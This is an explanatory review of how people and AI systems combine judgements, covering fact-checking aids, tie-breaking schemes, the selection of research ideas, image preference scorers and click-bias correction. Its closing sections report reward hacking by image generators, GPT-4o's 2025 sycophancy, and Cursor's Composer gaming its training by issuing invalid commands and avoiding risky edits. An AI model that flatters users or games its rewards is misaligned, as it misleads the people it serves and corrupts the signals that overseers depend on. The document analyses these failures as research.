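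The researchers then split participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave them different parts of the AI's output on the low-confidence sentences. Only the search results and quoted evidence, shown without reasoning or a verdict, clearly improved accuracy overall. They raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided).

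Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy further, to 86%, when the AI was right, but lowered it significantly below that of unaided people when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A verdict with a confidence figure also misled people, even though the interface warned them that the AI could be wrong and the confidence figures were fairly well calibrated.

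Quoted evidence may have worked better than the explained answers in the two-answer experiment because people can judge a quotation for themselves, while an answer with an explanation mostly gives them the model's conclusion. However, this comparison is across different tasks and models. Quoted evidence may also be biased, because the AI chooses what to quote, and a persuasive selection could mislead people as much as a stated conclusion could.

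With majority verdicts from people who saw the evidence, routing reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement may come from practice, because these people took part later and many could have done the task before. By a third round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, seeing the evidence gave no detectable benefit, and seeing the model's full output with its verdict and confidence made people worse. Help that suits beginners may hinder experienced raters, so a result from one session is a poor guide to how a permanent team will perform.

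### Showing people answers that contradict each other

Sampling a model repeatedly often produces contradictory answers, and a system could show them instead of reporting only the most common one. A person who sees one confident "yes" and one confident "no" at least learns that the model is unreliable on this question.

In one of Jain and colleagues' ten groups, people saw two complete fact-checks for each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. They did no worse than unaided people when the AI's overall verdict was wrong, so seeing both sides seems to have prevented the over-reliance that a single fact-check caused. But they also did no better when the verdict was right. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored both fact-checks. People who saw both were significantly less accurate than those who saw only the evidence.

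Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments with a similar outcome, in which explanations for opposing answers made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but more likely to ignore it when it was right. This makes sense if the two explanations are about equally persuasive, because the reader no longer knows which answer the model ranked higher and has no new way to decide. Two contradictory answers would be more useful if they revealed a specific disagreement that the reader could settle, such as a date to look up.

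Disagreement among samples could also signal when to ask a person, but its value depends on the task. A model that answers a question inconsistently probably can't answer it reliably, but the person may not be able to either. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which at most three of the model's five answers agreed. When only one side was right, people were right on 33 questions about cultural knowledge and Sonnet on 17. On reasoning puzzles, people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17.

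### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

If seeing the model's answers makes people repeat its errors, one remedy is to hide those answers. In the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The method needs no confidence scores or training data.

*Beyond AI advice* gives a formula for its accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Let H be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their errors are independent. The final answer can be right in three ways: both are right at the start, only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. Adding these gives

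accuracy = H·A + H·(1 − A)·H + (1 − H)·A·H

If people are right 70% of the time and an AI 80%, the combined accuracy is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168, or 82.6%, which is higher than either alone. The person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so every 100 cases take 138 human judgements.

The result is better than one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. Beating the AI is harder. Rearranging the formula shows that it happens only if

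(H / (1 − H))² > A / (1 − A)

In words, the square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds. That gives a minimum level of skill for any AI:

| Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy each person needs |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% |
| 80% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 99% | 90.9% |

People can be much less accurate than the AI and still improve the result, because it takes two of them to overrule it. This requirement is easier to meet than the one for choosing from a shortlist in the Mallows model, where a person had to be nearly as accurate as the algorithm. But the comparison favours the tree because the tree uses up to two people, and the independence assumption favours it too. If people and the AI tend to get the same cases wrong, they will agree on wrong answers, and those cases won't reach a tie-breaker.

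The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and judging whether headlines were true. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI and calculating what the rule would have produced. They compared the results with the final decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

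The tree did better because it accepted more of the AI's correct answers. When people's first judgement conflicted with correct AI advice, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas independent tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree was worse at rejecting wrong advice. People who had been right kept their answer against a wrong AI 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The tree still gained more than it lost because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

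This complicates the case for independence. Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues worry that people accept too much from the model, but people accepted too little on these ten datasets, as did the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data. In several of these studies people judged before they saw the AI's answer, so they may have anchored on their own answers. The tree avoids both problems because nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI.

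The tree's main drawback is that it needs a second person to break ties. Ties arose in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the comparison with a single advised person leaves out this extra work. An organisation could limit the expense by having junior staff judge first and keeping its best people for ties. The least accurate third of participants gained 17 points more from the tree with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third than from receiving AI advice themselves.

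The tree does worse than the AI alone when people can do little better than guess. On a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, and the formula puts the tree at about 70%. Across 16 experimental conditions, the tree did clearly better than advice with explanations in 11 and clearly worse in three. Those three all used the hotel-review task.

By the same formula, lay people could just about have contributed to Jain and colleagues' fact-checking. With individuals at 75.1% and the AI at 87.7%, the tree would reach about 89%, if errors were independent, which is close to what routing achieved. On Xu and colleagues' questions it would have done harm. Individuals there were right 43.5% of the time, and matching a model at 68.9% would take about 60%. (Many of those questions had more than two possible answers, so the figure is only a guide.)

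This is a serious restriction for overseeing AI that outperforms people. The tree requires people to answer the question themselves, and on the hardest questions they usually can't. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge included in Xu and colleagues' study, even the majority answer of three lay people was right only 12.5% of the time. Some of those people might still have recognised a right answer if they had seen the evidence, but they couldn't do so under a rule that hides the model's work.

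## Research ideas: an expert reselecting from a model's proposals

Unlike exam questions, research proposals have no answer key, so researchers can't count how many of a model's errors a person corrects or how many new ones the person introduces. A proposal can be original but impractical, or sound but dull, and finding out whether it works can take months. Researchers can still compare a person's choices with a model's by asking other experts to rate the proposals each picked.

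In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) mainly wanted to know whether a language model's ideas could match those of experts. They also had a person choose from the ideas the model had ranked, and they sent both the model's top-ranked ideas and the person's choices to reviewers who did not know where any idea came from. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics, including coding, mathematics and social bias.

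### 4,000 ideas and a tournament

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long out of date. For each topic, it searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. The researchers dropped an idea as a duplicate if its similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, which left about 200 ideas, or 5%. Some of the remaining ideas were still very similar. For example, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" counted as two ideas because their similarity was 0.77.

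The model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and then ranked them. It was poor at predicting review scores directly but better at choosing between two proposals. The researchers tested this on 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, which they rewrote as proposals. They paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked the model which had been accepted. It was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4o.

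Comparing every pair among 200 proposals would take 19,900 comparisons, so the researchers used a Swiss-system tournament. In each round, the model compares each proposal with another that has a similar number of points, and the one it prefers gets a point. Five rounds take only 500 comparisons, but they produce a coarse ranking. About six of the 200 proposals will finish with five points and about 31 with four. The study needed 11 ideas on factual accuracy, so roughly five of them must have come from the group tied at four.

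When the researchers ran the same tournament on the conference papers, the top ten after five rounds had an average review score of 6.42 and the bottom ten 4.69. They chose five rounds because the gap was widest there and narrowed after a sixth, so this gap probably overstates how well the method works on new proposals.

### Two selections from one pool

Each selection contained 49 ideas, with the same number on each topic. One consisted of the model's top-ranked ideas. Chenglei Si, the study's first author, picked the other by hand from everything the model had generated. Another 49 ideas came from experts, mostly PhD students, who each had ten days to write one. A language model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10.

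| Average rating | Experts' ideas | Model's top-ranked ideas | Si's picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both selections of AI ideas got significantly higher novelty ratings than the experts' ideas in all of the researchers' analyses. Only Si's picks also got a significantly higher overall rating (p = 0.04), and that result was borderline (p = 0.06) when the researchers treated each idea, instead of each review, as one data point. The experts may have had better ideas to offer, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

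The paper reports no direct test of whether Si chose better than the model. Si's selection significantly beat the experts' ideas and the model's did not, but that doesn't show that the two selections differ from each other. The paper's figures allow a rough test of that difference. The selections shared 17 ideas (the paper's own table adds up to 18), which can't contribute to any difference between them. The gap of 0.49 in the overall rating must therefore come from the other 32 ideas in each, where Si's picks averaged about 0.75 points higher. If those ideas vary as much as the full selections do, this is about 2.3 standard errors, or p ≈ 0.02. Correcting for the five ratings in the study raises p to about 0.12.

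The gaps on the other four ratings were between 0.08 and 0.27. When the researchers compared each reviewer's ratings of AI ideas with the same reviewer's ratings of the experts' ideas, the model's selection did slightly better than Si's on novelty. The results suggest that a person improved on the model's selection, but only for the overall rating.

Si's selection and the model's shared 17 ideas, while two random selections from these pools would share only about two. The overlap is therefore far larger than chance would produce, although anchoring could explain some of it if Si saw the model's ranking while choosing. Si and colleagues consider the overlap small and cite it as a reason to distrust the model's ranking.

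### One selector and reviewers who disagree

Si helped to design the study and, according to the paper, expected the AI's ideas to beat the experts'. This expectation can't have swayed reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea. But as with Althöfer's chess experiments, the result comes from one chooser, and another expert might have done better or worse.

The reviewers also often disagreed. The researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's ratings to find the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group sorted them the same way. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for the ICLR papers, whose reviewers could see results.

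The model's ranking matched the reviewers' ratings 53.3% of the time on the proposals, compared with 71.4% on conference papers. The conference papers may have differed more in quality, and the model's training data may have included some of them. The test on the proposals covered only about 65 ideas, so its standard error is around six percentage points, which is too large to show that the model was a worse judge than the reviewers or better than chance.

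Reviewers' overall ratings correlated with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10). Someone who picks exciting proposals will therefore get good overall ratings whether or not the projects are practical.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the first study (24 from the AI, 19 from experts). The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and each wrote a short paper. New reviewers then rated the papers without knowing whether an idea came from the AI or an expert.

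| Average rating | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower on all four, though with 43 projects this difference could be due to chance.

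Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether a method worked, whereas reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed it would. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Another had excited a reviewer because it called for native speakers to judge the results, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas, and leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

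Some of the fall may be luck. The AI ideas in the follow-up averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. A second group of reviewers would probably have rated them a little lower even without any experiments, which could account for perhaps half a point of the nearly two-point fall.

The early ratings barely predicted the later ones, which is the more worrying result for someone choosing among proposals. For AI ideas, the rank correlation between the two was −0.09 for the overall rating and −0.39 for excitement. With 24 projects, neither is clearly different from zero, and ratings from a few reviewers who disagree would correlate weakly even if experts had some foresight. But Si's advantage over the model was measured by these early ratings. The follow-up compares AI ideas with experts' ideas, not Si's picks with the model's, so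 it doesn't show whether Si's picks would have made better projects.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

A choice between research ideas can be marked right or wrong if the question is narrow enough. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods that a published paper had tested on the same benchmarks and asked experts which had done better. Groups of five judged 45 pairs in their own fields, each expert spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 (48.9%), no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after the answers were scored, raises accuracy to just 60%.

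The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature. This system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%). Its lead of seven pairs could be luck, but it also scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ideas from the execution study.

Models without that training scored about 50%, but they may still have had some skill. The researchers marked a model wrong whenever its answer changed with the order of the two ideas, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites other work in which models picked the better of two ideas more often than chance.

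A trained model may therefore be better than an expert at predicting which method will win on a benchmark. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for this task, aiming to shortlist ideas before anyone runs an experiment. Neither system evaluates whether the research question is worth asking.

### Models as judges of ideas in 2026

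On at least some tests, recent models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several models rate 72 ideas, and GPT-6 Astra had the best result. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared automated novelty ratings with those of experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and 50 people with relevant degrees to choose between finished research reports written by AI systems. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, collected over 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists and tested 14 models against them.

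| Study | Material | Model's agreement with experts | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | 72 ideas | correlation 0.59 | correlation 0.57 |
| *Ground, Iterate, Trace* | 98 proposals (novelty only) | correlation 0.39 | correlation 0.40 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 10 pairs of reports | 68% | 58% |
| Chen and colleagues | pairs of proposals | 73% (best model) | 57% |

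These results are weaker than they look. The last row's two percentages may not be strictly comparable, and the 68% has a confidence interval of 54% to 80%. The novelty judge's developers also used the same 98 proposals to choose its settings. The 72 ideas came from six systems, so some of the agreement may come from telling good systems from bad ones. That is probably easier than ranking ideas from a single pool, as Claude had to do.

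Matching the experts is also a low standard when they disagree so much. A model can be very consistent without being right. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), three model judges choosing between pairs of hypotheses agreed at 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People comparing pairs of computer-science ideas reached 0.44. The models may share a preference that has little to do with scientific value. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) found 87% agreement between people and a model, but only on 39 cases in which the human verdict was decisive and the model's was stable.

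Models seem to be weakest at judging whether a project would work. In *Ideation Arena*, they agreed with experts least on feasibility. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the only rating on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another, and the experts also found soundness hard to agree on. Reviewers in the execution study could assess these qualities properly only after seeing the experiments.

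Model judges may also favour other models' work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared automated judges with 25,139 expert ratings and found that the judges agreed only weakly with the experts and rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. In *MIRAI* (2026), GPT-5.4 preferred research ideas selected by a language model about three to one over those selected by a program that predicts a paper's impact. The paper warns that two language models agreeing on a set of criteria doesn't show that either can recognise important research.

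### Ideas missing from the pool

An expert can select only from the ideas in the pool. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, extracted the central ideas of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each paper and asked for a new idea. Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of the generated ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Turning on extended reasoning made the ideas even more alike in both models on which the researchers tested it.

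The study measures the variety of ideas, not their quality or the models' ability to rank them. The comparison is also uneven, because the human ideas had already passed their authors' own scrutiny and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Still, the gap is large for some kinds of idea. Replacing one component of an existing method was the main step in 9.1% of the human ideas but 0.9% of those from the two models the researchers examined most closely. At those rates, an expert choosing from 200 ideas would find about 18 of this kind if people had written them, but only about two if the models had.

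Software can also choose among ideas by running the experiments and keeping the ideas that work. When Si and colleagues tried this in 2024, their program often skipped or altered steps in the methods it was testing. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes later work by Si and others in which a search guided by automated experiments outperformed the baselines. But when they used the results as a reward for training the model, its ideas could become less diverse.

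## Generated images: training a ranking on people's choices

When an expert picks the best of a model's research proposals, that selection improves, but the model ranks the next batch the same way. If a developer trains the scoring model on such picks, each pick can improve later rankings too. Training also makes bad picks matter more. A bad pick normally spoils one output, but a mistake that many choosers share can become part of the score and affect everyone who uses the system.

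Image generators suit this approach because their users often look at several pictures anyway and know what they want. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a website where people could type a prompt describing an image and get two versions. The user picked the better one or declared a tie. The site then replaced the rejected image with a new one, repeating this until the user changed the prompt. People were more engaged and agreed with each other more often in this setup than when the researchers showed four images, or two without a tie option. The data for their experiments contained 583,747 training examples from 4,375 people and 37,523 prompts.

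### A scorer trained on half a million choices

The researchers used these choices to train PickScore, which scores how well an image satisfies a prompt. They started from CLIP-H, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a text. They tested how well PickScore and others predicted users' choices on 500 new prompts. A correct prediction earned one point. If either the prediction or the user's answer was a tie, but not both, the prediction earned half a point.

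| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| People who had not written the prompt | 68.0% |
| HPS, trained on ratings from a Discord channel | 66.7% |
| ImageReward, trained on paid workers' rankings | 61.1% |
| CLIP-H, without further training | 60.8% |
| A predictor of beauty that ignores the prompt | 56.8% |
| Random guessing | 56.8% |

Kirstain and colleagues overstate PickScore's performance by calling it "superhuman". On 500 examples, its 2.5-point lead over people could be due to chance. Those people were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they saw the prompt but didn't know what its writer had in mind. PickScore can therefore guess a stranger's choice about as well as another stranger can. The test doesn't show that it could replace the user's own pick, because the user, like a typist using a predictive keyboard, knows what they intended.

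PickScore was also useful for ranking. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts and used PickScore to choose one image per prompt. Human judges preferred its choice to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time, to the beauty predictor's 85.1%, and to a random image made from the plain prompt 71.4%. Most of the 100 images came from prompts with added phrases such as "award-winning, professional". These phrases seem to have made the images worse on average, since judges preferred PickScore's choice more often, 82.0% of the time, when the random image was drawn from all 100.

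Researchers still use PickScore in late 2026. For example, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it to measure image quality. Newer scorers use larger models and learn from more choices. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes one, HPSv3, which learned from about a million comparisons. Its successor is *HPSv3++* (2026).

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a scorer on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which models made them. They also trained scorers on fewer votes and used each scorer to retrain the same image generator, FLUX.2-dev. An AI judge preferred the retrained generator's images to the original's 53.7% of the time when the scorer had learned from 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000,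 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. More votes helped, but the gain from each additional vote shrank quickly.

All these scorers learn one ranking for everyone. Song and colleagues' sushi simulation showed that a shared ranking can serve people with unusual tastes badly. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead uses the choices of 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users to learn a separate ranking for each.

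### How one choice changes the scores

PickScore learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts a user's choice from the gap between two scores. The training *loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the user's actual choice. It is near zero when that probability is close to one, and large when the probability is close to zero.

Suppose the model gives two images scores of 2.0 and 1.4. The gap of 0.6 means a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or 64.6%, that the user will choose the first image, and 35.4% that they will choose the second. The loss is −ln(0.354), or 1.04, if the user picks the second image, and 0.44 if they pick the first.

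To reduce the loss, training lowers the first score and raises the second. Each score changes by a step size that the developer sets, multiplied by 0.646, the probability the model gave to the image that lost.

| Step size | New scores | New chance that the first is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 and 1.46 | 61.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.68 and 1.72 | 48.9% |

The small step narrows the gap and the large one reverses it. Small steps are safer because one choice is weak evidence. The model's scores already gave the second image about a one in three chance of winning, so this pick may not mean that the scores were wrong. If 64.6% of users do prefer the first image, the frequent, small updates in its favour balance the rarer, larger updates against it, and the gap stays at 0.6 on average. A tie counts as half a choice for each image. In this example, it would move the scores toward each other less than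 a quarter as far as a pick for the second image would.

Because training adjusts the model's weights rather than individual scores, a choice between two pictures also shifts the scores of similar pictures that nobody has compared, which can correct the ranking beyond that pair.

### What a choice leaves out

A choice shows only that the user preferred one image to another. The formula uses only the gap between their scores, so it doesn't distinguish a pair of good images from a pair of terrible ones. The tie button doesn't help, because a user may press it in both cases. Choices also give no direct evidence about images the user never saw, so the scores for those images are guesses based on similar ones.

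The absence of a choice is even harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with software that suggests code as a programmer types. The software records a rejection if the programmer doesn't accept a suggestion within 10 seconds, so someone who looks away to answer the phone counts as having rejected it.

People may also pick an image because of its position. Pick-a-Pic kept the winning image on the screen and replaced the loser, so a user who tended to pick the image on the left would have recorded several wins in a row for the same image. Kirstain and colleagues don't report checking for this.

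The clearest evidence of such an effect comes from web search. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eye movements while they used Google. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result may usually have been better, so the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and had other people judge which looked more relevant. The table combines the normal and swapped searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

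| More relevant result | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| The one shown first | 34 | 2 |
| The one shown second | 15 | 9 |

The more relevant result got 94% of these clicks when it was first but only 38% when it was second. The numbers are small and the students were using the Google of two decades ago, but the preference for the first result appeared in both the normal and the swapped searches. (Fingerprint examiners, who had to reach a conclusion about every candidate, showed no clear effect of position.)

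### Correcting for position

Randomising the order is the simplest remedy. Suppose 60% of users prefer image A, and being on the left adds ten percentage points to an image's share of the choices. If A is always on the left, it will get 70%. If a coin toss decides which side A is on, it will get 70% when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, which averages to the correct 60%.

Shuffling two images doesn't inconvenience the user, but shuffling a page of search results would move the best ones down the page. One alternative is to learn only from the results people skip. If someone clicks the third result, they probably saw the first two and liked them less. Preferences inferred this way from ordinary searches matched human judges 81% of the time, not far below the 90% agreement between judges. But these preferences always favor a lower result over a higher one, so a system that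 learns only from them tends to reverse its ranking.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* avoids this problem by giving more weight to clicks in places where people seldom look. The *propensity* of a position is the chance that a user looks at it, and the method divides each click by that chance. Suppose users look at the first result 90% of the time and the fourth 30% of the time:

| | Result A, shown first | Result B, shown fourth |
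|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 270 | 150 |
| Chance that a user looks | 90% | 30% |
| Clicks divided by that chance | 300 | 500 |

The raw clicks favour A. But among users who looked, 30% clicked A and 50% clicked B, so B should rank higher.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, estimate the propensities by occasionally swapping the top result with a lower one. Because the same result appears in both places, any difference in its click rate must come from its position. If 36% of users click it at the top and 12% click it in fourth place, the fourth position has a third of the first position's propensity. The method needs only this ratio, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

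A test of the weighted method on a search engine for scientific articles used a week of swaps and three weeks of ordinary clicks. Each comparison mixed the results of two rankings on one page and counted which ranking's results people clicked more. The weighted method won 95 searches and lost 60 against the same method trained on raw clicks, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48. In simulations, extra data hardly helped the unweighted method, because more clicks don't remove a bias that they all share. With enough clicks, the weighted method came close to a ranking trained on complete human ratings.

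The weights can also amplify noise. A click in a position that only 1% of users look at counts as 100 clicks, so a single slip of the mouse could distort a small dataset. Developers can limit this by capping the weights, but that leaves some of the bias in place. The weights used in practice can be much smaller. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) uses weights that rise from 1 for the top search result to 2.51 for the tenth. It bases them on the click rate at each position, which is cruder than swapping because the top results also get more clicks for being better.

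Weighting clicks can't correct the ranking of a candidate that users had no chance to see, because it has no clicks to weight. If an image generator makes 100 pictures and always shows the two with the highest scores, the developer can't learn from users' choices that the picture ranked fiftieth was the best. To find that out, the developer would have to show lower-ranked pictures now and then, and accept that users will sometimes get a worse pair.

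### When a generator exploits the score

Correcting for position doesn't correct people's other biases. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many choices, but if most people favour the same irrelevant feature, such as length or polish, the scorer will learn to give higher scores for it. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scored a more attractive image above one that matched the prompt better.

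A small bias like this may do little harm when the score only ranks a few finished outputs. It is more dangerous when a developer trains the generator to get higher scores, because the generator can then produce outputs unlike any that people compared. Suppose each extra paragraph makes an answer 0.1 points less useful, but raters' taste for long answers adds 0.2 points to its score. Every extra paragraph raises the score by 0.1, so training will teach the generator to keep adding them. After 20 extra paragraphs, the score is two points higher and the answer is two points less useful. This is *over-optimisation*, and researchers call a generator's exploiting such flaws *reward hacking*.

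Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev only to raise a preference score. The score kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. The AI judge preferred the retrained generator's images only 50.7% of the time with the Arena scorer and 46.1% with PickScore, even at the best point in training. For a second generator, Ideogram 4, the figures were 26.6% and 33.4%. The images increasingly left out things requested in the prompt. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that generators can also exploit brightness, contrast and saturation.

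Ban and colleagues addressed this by adding checklists. A language model turned each prompt into an average of about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a set of keys, and the generator earned a reward for each "yes". With this reward and the Arena score together, the AI judge preferred the retrained FLUX.2-dev 58.9% of the time. But the generator sometimes added unwanted objects that made a "yes" more likely. One prompt asked for toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Adding a second checklist, which penalised such objects when the prompt called for strict adherence, raised the judge's preference rate to 64.2%.

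The researchers then looked through 205 remaining failures and found two recurring faults, garbled text and photographic realism in pictures meant to look like illustrations. They added detectors for both. A detected fault cancelled any above-average preference score, but an image earned nothing extra for passing. When they tried rewarding images for passing instead, the AI judge's preference for the retrained generator fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. This fits their concern that any reward for passing a test gives the generator something else to exploit.

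In blind votes on Arena, people also preferred the final version of FLUX.2-dev, made by averaging the weights of two retrained versions, to the original. It rated 69 Elo points higher, so it should win about 60% of comparisons between the two. These votes are better evidence than an AI judge's verdicts, but they come from the same website as the votes used to train the scorer. If Arena's users share a bias, a generator that exploits it will win more votes.

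### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Language models can learn to exploit people's liking for agreement. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

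OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation:

| Change | OpenAI's early assessment |
|---|---|
| A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Can favour agreeable answers, and probably amplified the problem |
| Better use of memory about the user | Made sycophancy worse in some cases, but no evidence of a broad effect |
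| Fresher data | May have contributed |
| All the changes together | Weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check |

The last row shows how a useful signal can do harm. In an invented example, the main reward takes 0.1 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.5. If the main reward has 90% of the weight and ratings have 10%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.04 points. If the weights are 80% and 20%, flattery raises it by 0.02, and training will encourage flattery.

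In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the problem came from user ratings or give results for versions trained without each change, which would be the obvious way to find out. The company put more emphasis on feedback in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it admitted that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is less informative than a choice between two answers, because the user doesn't see the franker answer they might have preferred.

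Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely for that reason, a decision it now calls wrong. The company lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so this trial partly checked the update against the same signal used to train it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

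### Learning from users' choices in products

Some companies now retrain their models on users' behaviour many times a day. The code editor Cursor suggests changes that a programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the editor learns from these decisions. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

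0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The benefit was that they had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the work in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. They report that they can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these small gains.

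Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. The training system originally discarded any example containing an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers found and fixed both problems. They argue that such exploits are more likely to be caught in real use, because users who need to get work done will notice them. That is plausible for code, which often visibly fails when it's wrong, but less convincing for conversation, where users may like the problematic behaviour, as the GPT-4o trial showed.

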